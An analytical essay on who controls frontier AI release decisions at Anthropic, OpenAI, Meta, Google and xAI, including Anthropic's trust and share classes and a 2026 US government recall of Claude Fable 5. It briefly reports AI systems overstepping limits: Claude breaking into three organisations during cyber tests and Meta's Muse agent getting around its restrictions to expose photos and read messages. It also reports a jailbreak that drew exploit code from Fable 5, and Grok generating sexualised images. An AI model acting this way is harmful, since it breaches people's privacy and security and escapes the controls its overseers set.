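The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. In 2023 it could elect one of the five. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, so that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

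The trustees also receive advance notice of board actions that could significantly change the company, and they can ask for any information they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when the expense would clearly outweigh the benefit.

The trust's purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's benefit, and it has no named beneficiaries. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no similar right for the public. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Delaware attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries and could bargain on their behalf.

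### Who votes for what after the listing

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in a sale that raised $81 billion, more than any other initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), divides the common stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
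|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Ordinary matters, with one vote per share |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

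Ordinary matters include the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven control the 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Those four could outvote all other stockholders combined. Their power doesn't depend on how many shares they own, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

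The board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes who held them in early October, shortly before the listing. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust could also fill a fourth seat, which was vacant.

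The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, but until it filled the vacant seat, it had chosen only three of the six directors. If those three had voted against the other three, Dario Amodei would have decided the outcome, because the chief executive breaks ties.

The front page of the prospectus says that the trust's directors will make up a majority of the board's "authorized members", which counts empty seats as well as filled ones. Any conditions on particular seats are in a later chapter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the full filing for his newsletter thezvi, confirms the majority but calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. If restrictions apply to that seat, the trust can freely fill only three of the board's seven seats.

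The founders' share will lapse once most of them have left. The board will then divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing. Staggered terms slow any attempt by outsiders to take over a board, so this change would strengthen the trust.

### The votes that can override the trust

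In 2023 Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and included what it called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the percentage. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) lists approval by holders of 75% of voting power as one of two routes to such a change before November 2025. An AI model checks the wiki's entries, so it is too weak a source to confirm the old rule, and it does not establish the current one.

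loops looked for the override in the certificate of incorporation that was in force in October 2026 and didn't find one. Under that certificate, turning Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. This doesn't contradict what Anthropic wrote in 2023. The failsafe could be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published, and loops concludes that it must be there.

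The listing introduced a new set of votes. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote through Class E, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Those pledges leave them with less personal wealth at stake, though they may be no less loyal to the founders. If the founders need only a simple majority of employees, that majority might follow a popular chief executive in a dispute with the trust, but if they need nine in ten, a small group of dissenters could block them.

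OpenAI's staff reversed the board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic staff who sided with the founders could reverse a board decision with a lawful vote. During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that a similar crisis couldn't happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could, in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The new votes make Israel's assurance more credible, but they do so by making it riskier for the trust to confront the founders.

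### Who decides on a release

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version in force until February 2026, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, decided whether a model was safe enough to release. Both are co-founders with a vote in Founder LLC. Before going ahead, they had to send the board and the trust their decision and reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, but they didn't need either body's approval. The board did have to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust.

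The trust has no vote on a release. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust also couldn't remove the chief executive or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it acts only through the directors it elects and removes. Like any board, those directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees read a report and thought a release was dangerous, they could try to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could replace those directors and hope the new ones would act before the launch. But a company can release a model within days of finishing its tests, and finding a willing director for a trillion-dollar company probably takes longer.

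The trust therefore has most of its influence when it chooses directors, long before any particular release. A chief executive who knows that most of the board cares about outside harm may never propose the releases it would refuse. But this works only if the directors know enough to recognize those releases. In the earlier example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, the board informs itself in only 20% of cases. Replacing an indifferent board with a public-spirited one that was no better informed would change the decision in at most that 20%, unless the new directors refused proposals they couldn't assess.

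None of the three directors the trust had elected by October comes from AI research. According to The Standard, Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing. Narasimhan has useful experience for the job, because he runs a company that can't sell a drug until a regulator has seen the evidence. But OpenAI's committee includes two machine-learning researchers, Kolter and Christiano, and can halt a release itself. The trust's choice of directors supports Mowshowitz's description of it as a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

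Anthropic has no counterpart to OpenAI's mission-only rule, so its directors must balance stockholders' interests against other interests even when deciding whether a model is safe.

### What the founders gain and what a delay costs

Anthropic's revenue depends on having a model that customers prefer to its rivals'. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure that Mowshowitz cites, up 45% from the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considers this a slowdown and attributes it mainly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, though he notes that others blame the season. He expected a recovery in the fourth quarter because of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. If he is right about the cause, one weak generation of models slowed the company's growth within months.

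Anthropic has also signed about $450 billion in cloud contracts over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The smaller figure alone averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with the roughly $67 billion a year that Anthropic would take in at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing, and it must pay for the computers whether or not it has a new model to run on them. A short delay wouldn't endanger the company, which had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

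According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI systems help build their successors, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That gives Anthropic a reason to use its best models internally as early as it can, whatever it decides about releasing them.

The founders have a direct interest in the share price. Each of the seven has between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares, including some options and other awards, according to Financial Express. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge weakens the profit motive by less than 80%. If a delay cut the value of one founder's shares by $1 billion, the founder would lose $200 million and the chosen charities would lose $800 million. A founder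 who believes that those charities save lives may care more about the charities' loss than their own.

The trustees don't make money from a release or lose any if the model does harm. They would share the blame for a disaster they could have prevented but get little credit for a useful model released on time, so if anything they have reason to lean towards caution.

Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt its finances and lower the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times. NDTV Profit reports that the company also says it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. They still help a cautious board, because investors who bought shares after reading them will find it harder to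 complain about a delay.

### Mythos Preview and the abandoned promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known act of restraint was releasing Claude Mythos Preview only to the Project Glasswing partners in the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave up income from general sales while the restriction lasted. The restriction also directed the benefit to defenders, which a simple delay wouldn't have done. If Commey is right that well-funded attackers find substitutes sooner than small defenders do, restricting access was better than delaying the release, at least for the defenders who got access.

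The commercial sacrifice may have been modest. The partners could become large customers, and the restriction strengthened Anthropic's reputation for caution shortly before it submitted its first draft prospectus, on June 1. No rule gave the trust a say in the restriction, so the decision is evidence about management's judgment more than about the trust.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had weakened the main rule that bound management. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped that promise and relied on published plans for improving safeguards and on risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

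There is a reasonable argument for the change. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model a few weeks later, pausing alone prevents little harm and gives influence to a company that may care less about safety. But the condition removes most of the promise's force, because the leading companies are rarely far apart and Anthropic will seldom have the lead that would oblige it to stop. A binding promise would also be most useful when a company is under pressure from rivals, because that is when it is most tempted to cut corners.

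If Anthropic followed its own procedure, the board approved the new policy and the trust gave its views. The trustees may have objected, or they may have found the argument convincing. Whichever it was, the structure didn't preserve the promise. (The strongest check on an Anthropic release so far came from outside the company, when the US government had Fable 5 suspended in June.)

### Pauses in the summer and the delay of November 2026

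On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Its staff found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On August 31, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. As at OpenAI, the harm came from testing, so requiring management to report to the board and trust before a release would not have prevented it.

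The delay Dario Amodei announced on November 30 is harder to explain as a response to embarrassment. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. The delay could run past January if the safeguards aren't ready, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026).

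Some of the measures are clearly a burden on the company. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build the next one. The wait is short, but it applies to internal deployment, where the old release procedure did little, and it slows the part of the business that the prospectus treats as essential.

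Six weeks is a long time when, by Amodei's estimate, only a few months separate the leading American companies. But Anthropic can keep selling its existing models during the delay and use the idle computers for customers or other research. It may also recover some of the time later. No outsider can check whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

The decision counts against the view that Anthropic will slow down only if everybody else does. Mowshowitz had drawn that conclusion from the prospectus, with an exception for the company's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic slowed down alone five weeks after filing the prospectus and eleven days after acquiring many new stockholders. The founders' 50.1% meant that those stockholders couldn't vote to replace the Amodeis over the decision. The founders' control would protect a reckless decision as well as it protected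 this cautious one.

Amodei doesn't think such voluntary steps are enough, and in the same essay he called for regulators with the power to block releases.

### Whether the trust could stop the founders

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, makes the basic case against the trust. Stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and Anthropic hasn't shown that the trust could do anything they dislike. Since the essay was written, the listing has changed which stockholders matter most. Outside investors now have less power over the trust's future than critics feared, and the founders have more. A business-ethics professor who wrote *What should I say publicly about accountability* worried about this, but considered the trust the best remaining way to hold an AI company's leaders to their mission.

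The trust's defenders reply that critics misunderstand its job, which is to safeguard against a slow drift towards profit as new people take over, not to manage the company day to day. They point out that the trustees have received reports before releases, and that the company's charter protected their right to elect most of the board. An override also has a legitimate use, because five trustees who choose their own successors and own no shares could make a serious mistake that nobody could otherwise correct.

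This is a good defence of the trust as a check on future managers or impatient investors. It is much weaker for a dispute with the present founders, who run the company, supply most of what the trustees know about its models, and could apparently overrule the trustees with the employees' support. No refusal by the trust is publicly known, so it is unclear how such a dispute would end. The trust's position should improve as founders leave and their share lapses. But Mowshowitz expects that to happen well after the period when Anthropic predicts the most dramatic advances in AI, and by then the founders will have made the riskiest release decisions.

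## Meta, Google and xAI: companies controlled by founders

Shareholders elect the directors of Meta, Google and xAI, as they do at most companies, and there is nothing like OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust above the board. But the founders hold most of the votes, so one or two people can choose the whole board.

### Who holds the votes

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, owns nearly all of the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, puts his holding at about 13% of the stock and 61% of the votes. Another proposal on the site, *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asks the board to phase out the extra votes, for instance over seven years.

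Such proposals can't pass without Zuckerberg's support. According to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026), shareholders rejected a slate of outside proposals at the annual meeting in May 2026. Class B shares had about 66% of the votes present, based on the share counts Meta (2026) reported, so a proposal backed by every Class A share present would still have lost by almost two to one.

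Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, but neither has a majority alone. The chief executive is Sundar Pichai, who could lose his job over a bad release.

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, and merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Filings from before the merger showed that he held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. xAI began as a benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024.

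### Who approves a release, and how the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the safety frameworks that twelve companies had in October 2025. It uses 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary), and two others reviewed the scores. The weighted criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who decides and who can object. The governance scores below come from a later revision of the assessment.

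| Company | Who approves a release | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A leadership team | 22% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate" governance body, not named | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | Not clearly specified | 17% | 16% |

No company did well. Anthropic scored highest at 35%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18.5%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the other frameworks would have scored only 52%. Meta, Google and xAI were close to the median overall but far behind the leaders on governance, where Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%. OpenAI scored 90% for oversight by a board risk committee, while none of the three scored above 10%.

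These grades are for written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. xAI defined the harm it wanted to prevent unusually precisely: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But in the revised assessment it scored only 5% for describing how it would prevent such harm, the lowest of the twelve. Meta committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival already offered the same capability, Meta could argue that the commitment didn't apply.

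Meta replaced its framework in April 2026. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta promises to deploy only models that meet the new framework's standards and to publish the reasons for its decisions. It doesn't say who decides whether a model meets those standards.

### What Delaware law requires of directors

Meta and Alphabet are Delaware corporations, so their directors must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and act in good faith for the company and its shareholders (the duty of loyalty). They may spend money on protecting outsiders if they can plausibly connect the spending to the company's long-run value. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess informed directors who had no personal stake in a decision, even if it turns out very badly. A board could therefore lawfully delay a model for six months or release it immediately.

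Directors must also monitor the company's central risks. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have required them to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, and not to ignore the warnings it produces. Shareholders rarely won such cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. That case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed. A dangerous model would probably be as central a risk to an AI developer as contaminated ice cream was to Blue Bell.

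But the Blue Bell shareholder sued over the company's losses from the outbreak, and damages in such suits go to the company, not to the people who fell ill. In Commey's notation, the duty to monitor gives directors a reason to find out about the expected harm $J$, but the duty of loyalty requires them to weigh only $\chi J$, the part that comes back to the company as lawsuits, fines or lost customers. In the worked example, a loyal and perfectly informed board would still release the model immediately, because the company does better that way.

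Meta's directors have faced such a suit. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, fined the company $5 billion in 2019. Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors for failing to oversee the company's handling of privacy, and the defendants settled in 2025 for $190 million. Because of the fine, the users' loss of privacy had also cost the company money, which its shareholders could try to recover from the directors.

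This indirect protection may be weaker at xAI. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and a 2025 Texas law lets companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the stock, to bring such suits.

### What founder control changes

A hired chief executive who delays a product may miss a quarterly forecast and lose their job. Zuckerberg can ignore unhappy shareholders for years, and did so while Meta lost more than $70 billion on virtual and augmented reality. He could also accept an expensive safety delay.

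Zuckerberg would also bear only a small part of the cost of a delay. If it took $1 billion off Meta's value, he would lose about $130 million and the other shareholders $870 million. A founder in this position bears the same small share of any loss whether he is cautious because he cares about the public or reckless because he wants to beat a rival or be remembered for building superintelligence. His financial interest is the same as the company's, because he gets 13% of any gain and bears 13% of any loss, but control lets him act on his other motives too.

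Some of the shareholders Zuckerberg outvotes have more financial reason than he does to care about harm to outsiders. A pension fund with a small stake in every large company owns part of the banks and hospital chains that criminals might attack with a released model, and it would lose money on those holdings if they did. Zuckerberg's wealth is mostly in Meta, so he would bear much less of the cost that falls outside the company.

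If a founder wants to release a model quickly, nobody inside the company can overrule him. OpenAI's directors removed Altman for a few days, but if Meta's directors tried to dismiss Zuckerberg, he could use his votes to replace them. Founder control is weaker at Google, where Page and Brin would have to agree with each other before they could overrule Pichai or the board.

### Muse and Meta's other releases

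In September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to focus on safety and security, without waiting for other companies to do the same. Muse is a consumer agent that can send a person's emails, make payments and book travel, though ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls it a model. Meta had released a model with a similar name, Muse Spark, in April.

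NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, a Reuters report, quotes Meta vice president Vishal Shah as saying that the company delayed Muse in April to make it more secure. By September, he said, it met Meta's minimum requirements for safety, security and privacy. But in the week of the launch, employees testing Muse still reported serious flaws. In one case, the agent got around its restrictions and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos.

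Just before the launch, Meta also fixed a vulnerability that could have let a Muse user into its sensitive internal databases, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). Meta had reason to fix this flaw even without a public-spirited board, because it put the company's own systems at risk.

Meta has less reason to protect people who don't use Muse. A later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, describes an employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she hadn't knowingly given it access. A colleague found that Muse could read notifications by default on Android phones. The sister hadn't agreed to let Meta's agent read her message, and as a non-customer she couldn't punish Meta by cancelling. Other employees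 received bank balances that weren't theirs. Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations (details the model had made up). By then people had downloaded Muse more than ten million times.

Meta's safety framework was never meant to catch problems like these. An earlier version covered only catastrophic outcomes from Meta's most advanced models, and the 2026 version still concentrates on severe risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

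Zuckerberg argues that companies can be trusted with these decisions because safety is already in their own interest. In the post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces in full, he says that people won't use agents that disobey them and that developers face significant liability if their models cause harm. The first argument works for harms that users notice, but not for harm done by a model that obeys a criminal. The second is stronger for Meta or Google, which could pay far more in damages than a small company could, but victims would still have to trace the harm to its source and win in court.

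The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that Zuckerberg also objects to companies "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them". He has a point, since a company that keeps its best model to itself gains a power that nobody else can check or defend against. He proposes wide access, so that everyone has an AI to secure their own systems. This works only if defenders can fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, and small organisations are often slow to install even the fixes they already have.

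Meta acted on this view in August, when it released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also used the occasion to criticise US restrictions for benefiting foreign laboratories. Open weights make founder control riskier, because a founder who later changes his mind can't withdraw them. Zuckerberg told his interviewer that some of Meta's work is closed, and he doesn't favour publishing everything.

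### Google and xAI

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and restricted access to it at first, as 9to5Google and other outlets reported. A company may restrict access to see how people use a model before releasing it widely, but it may also do so to ration scarce computing power or serve its best customers first. The restriction is therefore only weak evidence that Google gave up revenue for safety. Google opened access to an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's properties and tests, about three weeks later. It explained that the first version had been experimental.

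xAI has the worst record of the three. As Stelling and colleagues note, it released Grok 4 without a model card, even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Around New Year 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, had Grok turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million such images in eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

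xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. It tightened the rules further after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation. The people in the photographs were mostly not the ones using the tool, so their distress cost xAI little until governments became involved.

### Would a mandatory safety committee help?

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) examines OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and finds that their unusual structures are full of conflicts. It proposes changing corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI startups. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX aren't startups, so the law would have to cover more than startups to affect the companies in this section.

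A committee would make it more likely that a director had read the test results. It would also create records of what the directors knew, which would make it easier for shareholders to show bad faith if the directors ignored a clear warning. But a committee that met regularly and achieved little could help directors defend themselves, because they could cite it as proof that they had a monitoring system. Boeing's board set up an aerospace safety committee in 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. In January 2024 a panel still blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had failed to refit four bolts.

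The committee's members would have the same duties as other directors and would owe their seats to the same founder, so better information alone wouldn't lead them to delay a profitable release. They would also need something like OpenAI's mission-only rule, the power to stop a release, and protection against the founder replacing them for using that power.

The FTC has tried part of this at Meta. Its 2019 settlement required a privacy committee of independent directors whom Zuckerberg can't remove on his own. He must also certify every quarter that the company is complying with the order, and he risks civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely. That gives him a stronger personal incentive than a committee alone would, because he would bear those penalties himself, whereas other shareholders bear 87% of the company's financial losses. But releasing a product that turns out to be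 harmful wouldn't by itself expose him to these penalties.

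## How the US government held back two models in June 2026

A government can overrule any developer in its jurisdiction, even Meta, where nobody inside the company can overrule Zuckerberg. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had cleared. No federal statute requires developers to get permission to release a model, and President Trump had expressly declined to create such a requirement in an order he signed that month.

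### The order of June 2

The order was largely a response to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made government vetting mandatory. It also reports that the draft Trump abandoned in May called for 90 days' access to new models. Trump called off the signing ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

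The final version, Executive Order 14409, is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its testing provisions cover only what a model can do in cybersecurity, so helping people make biological weapons wouldn't bring a model under them. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting several other officials.

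A developer that takes part can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model before the public, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners receive it. The government may therefore see a model well ahead of its general release.

Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This gives developers only limited protection, because Section 5 lets agencies keep every power that other laws give them. An agency could therefore still block a release if another law allowed it. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court.

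The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, provides no new money, and may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

Trump's order gave no named role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's specialist testers within the Commerce Department's standards institute. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the institute test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements with CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The standards institute is consulted on the framework's design, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult it about a particular model. OpenAI responded to the order by asking for CAISI testing to be mandatory.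 The Decoder suspects a business motive as well as a safety one, because large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones.

### The recall of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026; Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

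Accounts differ on whether officials had objected beforehand. The Information reported that officials raised no objection when Anthropic told them of its plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. 9to5Mac cites an Axios report that the administration had tried to stop the release and failed. Both could be true if Anthropic heard different things from different agencies, since the order involves at least half a dozen agencies and puts none in charge of approving a release.

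At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

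The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, which made it a rare case of a government limiting internal deployment. It applied based on people's nationality, rather than what they were using the model for. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such a rule could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable.

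Anthropic disputed this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that withdrawing a model over such a finding would stop essentially all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic did support giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis.

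Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit. If these results are right, attackers gained nothing from this jailbreak that they couldn't get elsewhere, and the order to Anthropic didn't affect the other models. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had revenue at stake. Officials also couldn't know on June 12 whether a method that worked on simple flaws would work on harder ones.

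Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose money from the suspension. That makes its report more credible than a rival's would have been. But if one company's report can take another company's model off the market within hours, competitors will have a reason to look for jailbreaks and describe them as dramatically as possible.

### A doubtful legal basis

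Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to restrict access to an AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground fits Lutnick's restriction easily. The regulation, for example, concerns particular countries, whereas the restriction applied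 equally to Canadians and Russians, whatever their occupation.

It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law covered it.

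The government could reply that a foreign company can obtain some of the technology indirectly by training an imitation on a model's answers. But the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that people can also reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, and the regulations still don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that a dangerous answer might itself be controlled technology. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the whole model and didn't mention particular answers.

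Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were legal. Even a weak legal basis can be enough to hold back a model, because a lawsuit can easily last longer than the model's few months at the frontier. Anthropic complied within hours. Otherwise, it would have had to defy the government while it waited for a ruling.

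### The terms of restoration

The government eased its restriction on Mythos 5 first. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own from the restriction, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. For four days, some customers could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but no customers could use the safer Fable 5. This makes some sense, because the government could choose who used Mythos 5. It also meant that government agencies and large companies regained access before anyone else.

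Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). Fable 5 was available again on July 1, but Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its partners.

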